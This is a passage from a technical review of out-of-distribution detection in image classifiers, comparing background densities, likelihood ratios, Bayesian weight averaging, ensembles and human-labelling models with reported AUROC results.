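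The same formula also limits confidence across a whole neighbourhood of an image. Within a radius R of the image, p(x|in) is at most what it would be at the image if every ordinary centre were closer by R, and p(x|out) is at least what it would be if every background centre were further away by R. Meinke and Hein used these bounds to find the largest neighbourhood around each of 200 noise images in which the confidence of a ten-class classifier provably stays below 11%.

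They then searched these neighbourhoods for images on which each model was more confident than it was on the median ordinary image. They found one around every noise image on all five datasets for both an ordinary network and a network trained with flat targets on outliers, but never found one for their own model.

The results on unaltered images are less striking. The table gives the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images.

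| Ordinary images | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | Flat target on outliers | Meinke and Hein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform noise | 96.8% | 98.8% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 95.8% | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 photographs | 87.3% | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 78.6% | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| MNIST | Other handwritten characters (EMNIST) | 89.2% | 95.8% | 92.0% |

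The explicit densities provide a guarantee around noise and far from the data, but they have no advantage on photographs of things outside the known classes. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) explain in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* that Gaussian mixtures are too weak to give guarantees for images close to those of the known classes.

Their successor model keeps the formula but replaces the two densities with a network that estimates p(in|x) directly. They train this network with a method that computes an upper limit on its output when every pixel may change by a small amount. If p(in|x) stays below 5% under all such changes to an image, the confidence of a ten-class classifier stays below 14.5%, whatever the class network outputs. A constraint on the weights of the last layer also keeps confidence low far from the data.

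In this model, training on equal numbers of ordinary and outlier images amounts to a prior of 50% for "none", which Meinke and colleagues call highly conservative. Changing the prior afterwards adds a constant to the network's logit. If 1% of the images encountered in use contain none of the known classes, the constant is log 99, or about 4.6. For an image with a 90% probability of "none" under the equal prior, that probability falls to 8%.

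Changing the prior does not change the order of the scores, so the AUROC cannot be used to choose it. Meinke and colleagues did not know how often unfamiliar images occur, so they chose the constant by testing on their training outliers.

### Comparing two image models

For a detector that does not need class labels, the comparison between "some candidate class" and "none" depends on the likelihood ratio introduced earlier, here with the model of ordinary images on top:

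P(some class|x) / P(none|x) = [(1 − π) / π] × [p(x) / b(x)]

The ratio has one clear advantage over the image likelihood p(x) alone. Li and colleagues point out that changing the units of measurement changes an image's density but not the ratio, because the change multiplies both densities by the same factor.

The choice of background determines what the ratio can detect. With uniform noise as the background, b(x) is the same for every image, so ranking images by the ratio is the same as ranking them by p(x). Bitterwolf and colleagues use this equivalence to explain why the raw likelihood detects strange images so poorly. Using the likelihood is equivalent to using an ideal classifier that distinguishes ordinary images from uniform noise, and there is no reason to expect such a classifier to detect photographs of other objects well.

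The effect is extreme for whole images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 possible levels each, so a uniform-noise model of "none" needs 8 bits per value to encode any image. Suppose that a model of ordinary photographs needs only 2 bits per value for a smooth picture of a house number. The likelihood ratio then favours "some class" by more than 18,000 bits, although the picture contains none of the candidate classes. A 1% prior for "none" changes the comparison by less than 7 bits. "None" is therefore more probable only for images that need more than about 8 bits per value under the photograph model, such as noise.

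Ren and colleagues use a background that looks much more like the ordinary images. They assume that each image combines a background part, such as plain areas, with a semantic part that is typical of the known classes. Their method has three steps:

1. Train an image model on the ordinary images.
2. Train a second model of the same design on copies in which some pixels, typically 10% to 20%, have random new values. The changes destroy much of the semantic structure but preserve general properties such as the amount of empty space.
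3. Score each new image by the log-likelihood under the first model minus the log-likelihood under the second.

If both models predict plain areas equally well, those areas cancel out and the score depends on the rest of the image. Ren and colleagues tested this with clothing pictures as the ordinary images and MNIST digits as the unfamiliar ones. The first model's likelihood depended heavily on the share of black pixels and was usually higher for digits than for clothes, giving an AUROC of 8.9%. The ratio raised the AUROC to 99.4%. For CIFAR-10 and house numbers, it rose from 9.5% to 93.0%. For DNA sequences from newly discovered bacteria, which are related to the known ones, it rose only from 62.6% to 75.5%.

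These figures depend partly on tuning, because Ren and colleagues chose the amount of noise and another training setting using other unfamiliar images, which were letters in the first test and grey versions of CIFAR-10 in the second. The method also gave low scores to genuine but unusual clothes, such as striped dresses.

Despite its high AUROC, the ratio does not give a sensible probability of "none". The log-ratio was mostly positive on clothes but close to zero on digits. A log-ratio of zero leaves the prior unchanged, so with a prior of 1%, Bayes' rule would give a digit only about a 1% probability of "none". The second model describes noisy clothes, and digits fit it no better than they fit the first model. The AUROC is high because clothes fit the first model better than the second.

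Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that a classifier trained to distinguish ordinary images from background images could replace the two models, because ideal versions of both approaches rank images the same way. In their experiments the two approaches performed similarly. But when Ren and colleagues trained such a classifier on clothes and noisy clothes, its AUROC on the digits was only 45.5%. A network can learn to recognise added noise without learning anything that helps with a clean picture of a 7. The equivalence of ideal models does not determine how trained ones rank images from neither collection.

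### Keeping a place for a new class

The backgrounds so far come from noise, varied photographs or damaged copies. A Dirichlet-process mixture, a statistical model that allows an unlimited number of classes, derives the background from the known classes instead. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, apply it to images. A new image x gets these weights, which the model then divides by their sum:

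- for known class k: N_k × p(x | training images of class k)
- for a class not yet seen: α × p₀(x)

N_k is the number of training images in class k. The density p₀(x) is an average over all the classes that the model allows before training, and it plays the role of b(x). The constant α controls the prior probability that an image belongs to a new class. With 50,000 training images, α = 505 gives a prior of 1%. With ten times as many images and the same α, the prior falls to 0.1%, because a longer run of images from known classes makes a new class less likely.

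In the example with the two bell curves, we might assume that the class centres follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 5. An unseen class then has a density of about 0.011 at x = 10, which is easily enough to make it more probable than B. At x = 25, where the uniform background failed, its density is still about 5 × 10^−7, compared with about 3 × 10^−126 for B.

Linderman and colleagues fit their model to several hundred numbers that a trained network computes from each image, rather than to the pixels. They show that the simplest version of the model closely approximates an existing detector, the relative Mahalanobis distance. That detector compares an image's distance from the nearest class centre with its distance from the centre of all the training data, measuring both relative to the spread of the data. This gives the detector a Bayesian interpretation, as a comparison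 between the best-fitting known class and a class not yet seen.

The more flexible versions, which let classes differ in their spread, gave small and uneven gains. With ImageNet as the ordinary collection, the best version had an AUROC of 81.0% on unfamiliar images that resembled the ordinary ones, compared with 80.0% for the existing detector and 75.8% for the softmax confidence. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 76.5%, about four percentage points lower than the existing detector's. On CIFAR-100, none of the flexible versions detected unfamiliar images better than the existing detector.

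The model also depends on the features it is given. When Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and an ordinary Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%. If a dog's features resemble a cat's, the density for cats is high and the reserved class gets a low probability.

### Labellers who would disagree

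One can also define "none" without a density of images. *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure* (Wang and Aitchison, 2021) starts from how people build labelled collections. The makers of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet checked labels carefully and left out doubtful images, so an image's presence in the collection is evidence that it has a clear label.

In their model, S labellers look at an image independently, and each chooses class y with probability p_y(x). If all of them agree, the image enters the collection with that label. Otherwise its label is undefined and the image stays out. The probabilities are

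P(label y|x) = p_y(x)^S

P(undefined|x) = 1 − Σ_y p_y(x)^S

Labellers who must call a radio either a cat or a dog can only choose at random, so they will probably disagree. The following table applies the formula to ten classes. Wang and Aitchison use S = 10.

| One labeller's probabilities | Undefined, S = 2 | Undefined, S = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% for one class | 2% | 10% |
| 90% for one class | 19% | 65% |
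| 50% for each of two classes | 50% | 99.8% |
| 10% for each class | 90% | Practically 100% |

With ten labellers, an image is more likely to be left out than included even if each labeller has a 90% chance of labelling it correctly. To keep such effects from depending on an arbitrary number of labellers S, Wang and Aitchison multiply the odds of "undefined" by a factor that acts as a prior and that the network learns during training.

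Mukhoti and colleagues had objected that p(y|x) is undefined for images that the training source could not produce. In this model, p(y|x) is the share of labellers who would choose each digit if forced to, so the flat answer of 10% per digit now means that they would split evenly. The model relies on the empirical assumption that people would disagree about images with no digit. If a particular patch of noise led 90% of labellers to answer "8", ten labellers would all give that answer about 35% of the time, and the model would treat the patch as a fairly good 8.

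The formula also doesn't distinguish a digit that could be a 3 or a 7 from a patch of noise, as the background density did, because it treats both as having an undefined label. It uses only the class probabilities, so it does not test whether the image fits any class. If a network assigns 99.99% probability to one class for a patch of noise, the formula gives only a 0.1% probability that the label is undefined. Wang and Aitchison saw this in a two-dimensional test, where a network trained without outliers predicted undefined labels only near the boundary between the classes.

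The curation model becomes useful when training includes outliers. Standard training on outliers minimises a loss that researchers chose because it works, and that need not correspond to the probability of any data. The curation model treats each outlier as an observation that the label was undefined, and training maximises log P(undefined|x) for it. This quantity is highest when all the class probabilities are equal, so training under the curation model pushes them towards equality, as training on outliers with flat targets does.

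The flat-target loss penalises moderate confidence on outliers much more than the curation loss does. If the network gives an outlier 55% for one of ten classes and 5% for each of the others, the flat-target loss is 0.45 nats above its minimum, while the curation loss, with the odds factor at 1, is only 0.003 nats. The curation loss strongly penalises only near-certainty.

The curation loss comes from a likelihood, so it can be used in a Bayesian calculation that averages over several settings of the network's weights. Wang and Aitchison compared this combination with averaging without outliers and with flat-target training of a single network. Both methods that used outliers took them from shrunken ImageNet photographs. The table shows the AUROC.

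| Ordinary images | Unfamiliar images | Weight averaging, no outliers | Flat target, one network | Curation model with weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 91.7% | 95.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 89.4% | 88.2% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 90.4% | 93.3% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 76.0% | 75.2% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 81.0% | 77.9% | 89.7% |

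The combination performed best in every comparison, but we cannot tell from this experiment how much the curation formula contributed. That would require testing a network with weight averaging and flat targets, or one with the curation loss but no averaging. The tests also leave out photographs of similar objects, such as CIFAR-100 pictures shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier, which are harder to detect.

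*Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2021) turns the flat target into a likelihood more directly. It adds each outlier to the training data once under each of the K class labels, so a patch of noise appears as a 0, a 1, a 2 and so on. The log-likelihood of these K entries is the sum of log p(k|x) over all classes, which is K times the flat-target objective.

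This makes the flat target compatible with Bayesian methods, but the entries are fictitious, because noise is labelled as a 3 as often as a 7 when it is neither. Kristiadi and colleagues call the step a heuristic and regard an extra "none" class as cleaner. The extra class also performed best of the four ways of including outliers that they tried.

### What "none" has to look like

All these methods need some description of images that belong to none of the candidate classes, whether as a density, a set of outliers or an assumption about new classes. In 2025, Li and colleagues tested what happens when this description is wrong. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers in an extra class for everything else. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to anything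 in the extra class.

A CIFAR-10 classifier accepted most CIFAR-100 photographs, even though it had a reject class trained on varied photographs. When Bitterwolf and colleagues swapped the two collections, so that CIFAR-100 supplied the known classes, the classifier accepted 11.6% of house numbers but 93.9% of CIFAR-10 photographs. Its estimated probability of "none" was practically useless for the CIFAR-10 photographs.

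Describing "none" too broadly can also make a classifier worse at recognising the known classes. Li and colleagues found that training a CIFAR-10 network with flat targets on varied photographs improved its detection of most kinds of unfamiliar object, but its accuracy on altered images of the known classes fell by more than 10%. A network that has learned to be uncertain about a wide range of unusual pictures may no longer recognise a frog when the image is blurred or badly lit.

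Li and colleagues still consider an extra class for "anything else" the most natural correction, if its examples have something in common and represent what the classifier will encounter. Camera traps nearly meet this condition because most of their images without a candidate class are empty scenes. The same cameras supply thousands of these images, so a background model can learn what each clearing looks like without an animal. Self-driving cars don't meet the condition, because the unexpected objects on a road differ from one another and no collection made in advance can represent them all.

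## What averaging over uncertain parameters does

The classifiers in the previous section applied Bayes' rule to classes and mostly treated the parameters of their models, such as the centre of a bell curve or the weights of a network, as known. "Bayesian" also has a second sense, in which the parameters themselves are uncertain. A model of this kind starts with a prior distribution over the parameter values θ, updates it on the training data D, and averages its predictions over all the values that the data leave plausible:

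p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, θ) p(θ|D) dθ

This average is the *posterior predictive distribution*. A discriminative network can be Bayesian in this sense without modelling images. A generative classifier with fixed parameters is not Bayesian in this sense, even though it can use Bayes' rule to compute class probabilities.

Averaging over uncertain parameters lowers the confidence on an unfamiliar image only if plausible parameter values lead to different answers. The probabilities of the candidate classes still sum to 100%, because averaging does not add a "none of these" option.

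### Bell curves with unknown centres and widths

In the earlier example with two bell curves of fixed width, centred on −1 for class A and 1 for class B, the classifier was almost certain that x = 10 belonged to B. Suppose instead that it has to estimate each centre and width from a few training examples. For each class, it then averages the density of x over all plausible bell curves, and it applies Bayes' rule to the two averages.

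Far from the data, the widest plausible curves dominate these averages. If there is a 1% chance that both classes have a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the average density under B at x = 10 rises from about 10^−18 to 1.5 × 10^−5, with nearly all of it coming from the wide curve. The odds in favour of B fall from 485 million to 1 to about 9 to 1.

With the usual vague prior for an unknown mean and variance, the average over all bell curves is a Student t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. Its shape depends on its degrees of freedom, ν, which is the number of training examples minus one. At a distance d from the centre, measured in units of the curve's scale, the density is proportional to

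(1 + d²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2)

With six examples per class, ν is 5 and the exponent is −3. If both curves have a scale of 1, the odds of B over A at x = 10 are

[(1 + 121/5) / (1 + 81/5)]³ = (25.2 / 17.2)³ ≈ 3.1

The posterior probability of B is therefore about 76%. The next table compares the fixed bell curves with Student t curves of the same centre and scale.

| x | Fixed Gaussians | Student t, 6 examples per class | Student t, 101 examples per class |
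|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 92.7% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 99.9999998% | 75.9% | 99.996% |
| 100 | Practically 100% | 53.0% | 88.1% |

With six training examples, the confidence peaks near x = 2.4 and then declines towards 50%. With 101 examples, the classifier estimates the widths much more precisely, and its confidence at x = 10 is again close to 100%, even though that input is no more typical of B than before. Averaging lowered the confidence in the six-example case because the classifier had too little training data.

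The decline towards 50% also depends on the two curves having the same scale. If A has twice the scale of B, the odds far from both centres tend to 2^ν to 1 in favour of A. For ν = 5 that is 32 to 1, or a 97% probability of A, and for ν = 100 it is about 10^30 to 1. If the classes have different numbers of examples, the one with fewer has the heavier tail, so the classifier would assign any input far enough from both centres to that class, with a probability that tends to 100%.

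Heavier tails can also make it harder to recognise that no class fits. In the previous section, "none" had a prior of 1% and a uniform background, and its probability at x = 10 was practically 100%. With the Student t curves for six examples, that probability falls to about 84%, because a value of 10 is less improbable under A and B.

### Uncertain weights in a ReLU network

A discriminative network does not model the density of images, but its weights can be uncertain in the same way. Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network's confidence tends to 100% along almost any ray from the origin. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) examines what happens to this result when the weights follow a Gaussian distribution instead of having fixed values.

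They analysed networks with two classes and a single logit. Uncertain weights make the logit uncertain too, with some mean m and variance v. Averaging the sigmoid over this distribution gives approximately

confidence = sigmoid(|m| / √(1 + πv/8))

Far out along a ray, the network is a linear function of the distance, so m grows in proportion to the distance and v in proportion to its square. The 1 under the root becomes negligible, and the fraction approaches a constant that depends only on the ratio of m to the standard deviation √v. If m is twice the standard deviation, the confidence tends to sigmoid(2 / √(π/8)), or about 96%.

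In this limit, the logits are so large in magnitude that each sigmoid is close to 0 or 1, so the average is the share of plausible weight settings that give the class a positive logit. When the mean logit is two standard deviations above zero, the exact share is 97.7%, slightly above the approximation. Confidence stays below 100% because some plausible settings give a negative logit, but it falls to 50% only if the settings are evenly split between positive and negative.

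The earlier two-class example shows both the benefit of averaging and its limits. In that example, the digit 3's lead over the digit 7 was a − b, and the training 3s clustered around (4, 1). Suppose the weights of a and b, previously fixed at 1 and −1, are now independent random variables, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.3.

| Input (a, b) | Fixed weights | Standard deviation 0.1 | Standard deviation 0.3 |
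|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1), the centre of the training 3s | 95.3% | 94.8% | 91.5% |
| (5, 4) | 73.1% | 71.7% | 65.5% |
| (50, 40) | 99.995% | 91.8% | 69.6% |
| (500, 400) | Practically 100% | 92.4% | 69.7% |
| (400, 100) | Practically 100% | 99.999% | 98.0% |

Greater uncertainty about the weights lowers the classifier's confidence far from the training digits, but also lowers it on the digits themselves. The point (400, 100) in the last row lies in the same direction as the training 3s but a hundred times further out. Even with the larger uncertainty, the classifier is more confident there than on the 3s, because nearly all plausible weights agree on the class in that direction.

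Kristiadi and colleagues proved the corresponding limit for two-class ReLU networks, whether all the weights are uncertain or only those in the last layer. They obtained the Gaussian with a Laplace approximation, which uses the curvature of an ordinary trained network's loss to estimate how far each weight could move without making the fit much worse. The approximation needs no retraining and, under the formula above, leaves the boundary between the classes unchanged.

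The approximation requires a prior variance, which controls how uncertain the weights are. Kristiadi and colleagues chose it to make predictions confident on ordinary validation images and uncertain on uniform noise. Their method therefore used some images that belong to none of the known classes, but only to set this variance.

They then tested the networks on new noise images after multiplying every pixel by 100, which takes the values far outside the range of real images. A network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes had an average confidence of 98.9% on the scaled noise, higher than its 96.3% on real photographs. Averaging over the last layer's parameters lowered the confidence to 50.6% on the noise and 76.4% on the photographs, and raised the AUROC from 11.3% to 99.5%.

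The proof covers only two classes, and results with more classes were mixed. With noise multiplied by 2,000, last-layer averaging reduced the confidence of a ten-class CIFAR-10 network from 98.7% to 17.4%, but it left confidence at 99.9% for MNIST, with an AUROC of 9.6%. A more elaborate approximation that covered all the layers lowered the MNIST confidence to 55.6% and raised the AUROC to 97.3%, but it took 21.5 seconds to classify the test set, compared with 0.9 seconds for the last-layer method.

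### Disagreement among networks

A *deep ensemble* is a simpler way to average over weights. It averages the predictions of several copies of a network, each trained from different random starting weights. Li and colleagues regard it as a relatively accurate approximation to the posterior predictive distribution, because the copies usually reach different solutions that all fit the training data.

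An average discards information about the individual predictions. Suppose that two networks both give the digits 3 and 7 a probability of 50% each. Two other networks disagree, with one certain of the 3 and the other certain of the 7. The average is 50% for each digit in both cases. Researchers distinguish the cases by splitting the entropy of the average into two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the networks + mutual information

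In both cases the left side is 0.69 nats. This is all average entropy, which measures label uncertainty, when the networks agree that the digit is ambiguous, and all *mutual information*, the usual measure of parameter uncertainty, when they contradict each other. Mutual information can separate an ambiguous digit from an image on which the networks disagree, which a single set of class probabilities can't do. If both networks assign probability 1 to a patch of noise being an 8, the average entropy and the mutual information are both zero.

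Networks with different random starts do often agree on meaningless images, as two ImageNet networks did on most of the evolved fooling images.

Deep ensembles and Laplace approximations are shortcuts, so a poor result might be due to the shortcut rather than to Bayesian averaging. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) removed most of this doubt by sampling weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that can approximate the true posterior closely. Drawing 720 weight settings for CIFAR-10 took as much computation as more than 60 million ordinary training passes through the data.

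They compared the confidence of this averaged model with that of a 50-network ensemble and with two specialised detectors, the Mahalanobis distance and ODIN. ODIN rescales the logits of a single network and slightly alters the image. The table gives the AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary images.

| Unfamiliar images | Near-exact Bayesian averaging | Deep ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
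| CIFAR-100 photographs | 85.7% | 85.3% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| House numbers | 88.1% | 85.3% | 96.7% | 99.1% |

Near-exact averaging was slightly better than the ensemble but much worse than the specialised detectors on house numbers. More accurate Bayesian inference therefore did not make the averaged model the best detector, even with more computation than any practical system could use.

### Low uncertainty without nearby data

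Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) argued in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* that Bayesian inference does not guarantee disagreement between hypotheses on unfamiliar inputs. They imagined a model with only two hypotheses, g and h, which give different answers everywhere. A few training examples are enough to rule out h, leaving only g. Parameter uncertainty then disappears for all inputs, including those unlike anything in the training data.

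A neural network can represent far more than two functions, but a similar problem can arise. Suppose the model is a straight line through the origin, f(x) = wx, and all the training data lie near x = 5. The plausible lines then differ five times as much at x = 5 as at x = 1, although there are no data near x = 1. The model's uncertainty about an input depends on the functions its prior allows, not just on the distance to the nearest training example.

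D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, developed this objection using Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. An infinitely wide neural network with suitable random weights is a Gaussian process, and for regression its posterior can be calculated exactly. Approximate inference therefore can't be the cause of a bad result.

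A Gaussian process needs a kernel, which specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs are related. With a radial basis function kernel, the relation fades with distance, so training examples reduce uncertainty only nearby. After one exact observation at 0, with a length scale of 1, the variance at x is 1 − exp(−x²). It is 0 at the observation, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and almost 1 at a distance of 3. This uncertainty behaves roughly like a constant minus the density of the training data, so it is a reasonable detector of inputs far from that data.

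The kernel of a ReLU network lacks these properties. Its prior uncertainty differs from one input to another, and D'Angelo and Henning found no sign that the kernel measures distance. In two-dimensional experiments, the uncertainty of infinitely wide ReLU networks did not follow the outline of the training data. Finite networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo behaved in much the same way.

The same problem occurred with images. Infinitely wide ReLU networks trained to distinguish pairs of MNIST digits, using 1,000 images per pair, gave one test digit much higher uncertainty than one picture of clothing. The points of lowest uncertainty were not always digits. These are individual examples, not detection rates, but they show that even exact inference can give an image from a known class higher uncertainty than an image from an unknown one.

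The limit that Kristiadi and colleagues proved applies to inputs that become infinitely large. Real images that contain none of the known classes have pixel values in the normal range, so the networks can agree on them without contradicting that result.

D'Angelo and Henning showed that some networks, such as those with cosine activations, have priors close to the desirable kernel, but they also found that a prior can improve generalisation to unfamiliar inputs while making those inputs harder to detect. On data from a periodic function, a prior that favours periodic functions had a test error of 0.014, about half the 0.029 of the radial basis function kernel. Its predictions also had low uncertainty far beyond the training data, because it extended the periodic pattern there. Prior knowledge that improves predictions outside the training range therefore removes the uncertainty that a detector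 relies on.

### Averaging on altered images

Bayesian averaging can also reduce accuracy on images that do contain a known object. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) compares near-exact averaging with a single trained network on CIFAR-10. Averaging was over 5 percentage points more accurate on ordinary photographs, but on heavily pixelated ones its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the single network.

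The corner pixels of MNIST digits show the cause. They are black (zero) in every training image, so the weights attached to them never affect the predictions on those images. The training data therefore provide no information about these weights, and their posterior is the same as their prior, so each sampled network gives them random values. If fog or noise brightens the corners of a test image, these weights multiply nonzero values and disturb the rest of the calculation. Ordinary training avoids this by shrinking unused weights towards zero, so the corners have little effect on the network's output.

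Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proved that the same problem arises whenever pixels in the training images satisfy a fixed linear relation. On MNIST digits with added fog or altered brightness, one Bayesian convolutional network was no better than random guessing, while a deep ensemble was more than 90% accurate. Ensembles avoid the problem because each member is trained in the ordinary way.

These experiments concern altered images of known classes, where a correct answer exists. For an image that belongs to none of the known classes, the same random weights should be useful, because they make the sampled networks disagree. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose a prior that keeps the weights small in directions in which the training images do not vary. This prior makes the network more accurate on foggy digits, but it probably also removes some of the disagreement on noise, which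 they did not test.

### Uncertainty about the label

Li and colleagues make a more general objection to the whole approach. They argue that a classifier's uncertainty concerns which of the candidate classes is correct, not whether the image belongs to any of them, and that averaging over the weights does not change this.

They demonstrated the difference with ImageNet photographs that people had given several labels. One may show a desk, a keyboard and a mouse, all of them listed classes, so a good classifier should be uncertain which to choose. Scores based on the logits barely separated these photographs from those of unlisted objects, with an AUROC of about 60%. Networks also made the opposite error. They were as certain about photographs of striped surfaces as about ordinary images, and detection was close to guessing.

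These tests used single networks. Mutual information could avoid the first error, because when more than one label suits a photograph, several networks can all divide the probability among those labels in the same way. It does not prevent the second error, because networks that all use stripes to recognise zebras can all confidently label a striped curtain "zebra".

Li and colleagues also argue that parameter uncertainty is a poor basis for a detector because it shrinks as ordinary training images accumulate. With unlimited data, the posterior would concentrate on a single parameter value and the uncertainty would disappear. If parameter uncertainty were the right test, no image could then be out-of-distribution, which is absurd. In the Student t example, confidence at x = 10 likewise rises from 76% with six examples to 99.996% with 101.

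The argument was tested on images by applying a last-layer Laplace approximation to a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training images, the classifier got worse at detecting unfamiliar images, and its performance approached that of a network with fixed weights.

This argument does not apply equally to every weight. The corner pixels in MNIST are always black, and no number of additional digits would determine their weights, so some uncertainty remains in a fully Bayesian network after any amount of ordinary data. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, only the last layer was uncertain, and its inputs were features whose weights training images can determine much more easily. The argument is strongest for unfamiliar objects whose features resemble those of a known class, because the training data then determine the answer, even though it is wrong.

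### What parameter uncertainty estimates

Many researchers still regard parameter uncertainty as the natural signal that an image contains none of the known classes. Wang and Aitchison give the usual reason, that training data determine a classifier's output well for nearby inputs and poorly for distant ones. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) likewise says that parameter uncertainty should be highest on out-of-distribution inputs. It warns against relying only on the entropy of the averaged prediction, because that entropy also includes label uncertainty.

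Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, offer a different defence of measures such as mutual information. They accept that detection calls for another quantity, the ratio of the densities of unfamiliar and ordinary images. But they argue that these measures estimate the *regret*, which is how much worse the model predicts than an ideal model would, and that this is useful in its own right.

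Suppose 70% of people read a sloppy digit as a 3 and 30% read it as a 7, while a network assigns a probability of 90% to the 3 and 10% to the 7. The network's expected cross-entropy loss is 0.76 nats. An ideal model would assign 70% and 30% and still have an expected loss of 0.61 nats, because people disagree. The remaining 0.15 nats are the regret, and only this part could disappear with more data.

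They measured regret on real images using CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test photograph. They ranked 14 methods by how well each method's uncertainty identified photographs with high regret, and again by how well it detected unfamiliar images. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 for unfamiliar images similar to CIFAR-10 and 0.04 for very different ones. The correlations were higher, 0.64 and 0.47, on photographs of faces with many age estimates each.

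A Bayesian network can therefore be good at identifying which of its predictions are unreliable and still be poor at detecting unfamiliar images. Poor detection doesn't make parameter uncertainty worthless, but the detection task needs something else. Regret has no clear meaning for a patch of noise, because there is no distribution of correct labels to compare the prediction with.

### Better than which model, and on which images

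Claims that Bayesian models do better usually compare them with a single network of the same design, using confidence or entropy as the score. The gain in this comparison depends on the amount of training data and what the unfamiliar images look like. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) makes the comparison with at most 5,000 training images. The table combines its results, averaged over four collections of unfamiliar images, with those of Kristiadi and colleagues for last-layer averaging. All figures are AUROCs.

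| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Single network | Averaged over weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 500 | Clothing, letters and other characters | 46.8% | 85.8% |
| MNIST, 5,000 | The same | 79.4% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 | House numbers, CIFAR-100, scenes, textures | 90.5% | 91.2% |
| MNIST, standard set | Other handwritten characters (EMNIST) | 89.2% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-10, standard set | House numbers | 95.8% | 96.4% |
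| CIFAR-100, standard set | House numbers | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| CIFAR-10, standard set | Noise multiplied by 2,000 | 10.9% | 100% |

Averaging over parameters brings large gains for tiny training sets of digits and for inputs far outside the normal range. On photographs the gains are between about half a point and two points. Averaging lowered the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on house numbers from 62.5% to 45.9%, but it also lowered confidence on ordinary photographs, from 97.1% to 92.8%, and the ranking of images by confidence hardly changed. The two methods that averaged over all layers did slightly worse on house numbers than the single network.

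Some of the large gains also depend on comparison with a weak single network. In Raina and Schmah's experiments with 500 training digits, the single network classified only 84.2% of test digits correctly, compared with 92.6% for the Bayesian one. Changing the single network's score helped about as much as averaging over weights. When they scored it by the distance from an image's logits to those of nearby training images, its average AUROC was 86.0%, about the same as that of Bayesian entropy.

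The choice of score matters for Bayesian networks too. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, which started from weights trained on ImageNet, mutual information, which isolates parameter uncertainty, had an average AUROC of 68.7%, compared with 91.2% for the entropy of the average prediction. With 5,000 digits, the two scores were nearly equal.

*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ensemble of ten networks trained on ImageNet clearly outperformed a single network at detecting textures and photographs of plants outside the known classes. But evidential networks, which try to estimate parameter uncertainty with a single network instead of averaging over many, were among the worst methods.

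Ensembles have less of an advantage on harder photographs. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) compared several kinds of model on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs of objects outside the known classes, which researchers chose because an ordinary network confidently assigned them to known ones. Both single networks and deep ensembles separated these photographs poorly from ordinary ImageNet images. On the easier task of telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs, the ensemble's AUROC was comparable to the best model's.

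## What people report when there is nothing to recognise

The digit classifier ABS gives every digit a probability of about 10% when an image fits none of them. Schott and colleagues designed it to behave like people, who they wrote "would report a uniform distribution over classes for unrecognizable images". They gave no data for this statement, and it can mean two different things.

A uniform response could mean that a person who has to give a probability for every digit would answer 10% for each, or that when many people each choose one digit, every digit gets about a tenth of the choices. Neither implies the other. If a patch of noise looks very slightly like an 8, everyone might give the 8 a probability of 11% and the other digits just under 10% each, and then all choose the 8. If ten people are each certain of a different digit, their choices are perfectly even although nobody is uncertain.

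### How the question shapes the answer

When people look at a patch of noise and see no digit in it, their reports depend on which answers the experimenter allows.

| Question | Likely answer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the ten digits is this? | Some digit, from a random guess or a faint resemblance | Whether anyone saw a digit |
| What is this? (no list of answers) | "Static" or "a pattern" | Which digit fits least badly |
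| Which digit is this, or is there none? | "None" | Which digit fits least badly |
| How likely is it that each digit is present? | Near 0% for every digit | Little, since small differences between ratings can still show a preference |

A softmax classifier's output is always an answer to the question in the first row. Most experiments with people have used that question too, although Golan and colleagues collected a separate rating for each digit.

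### Forced choices as an image fades

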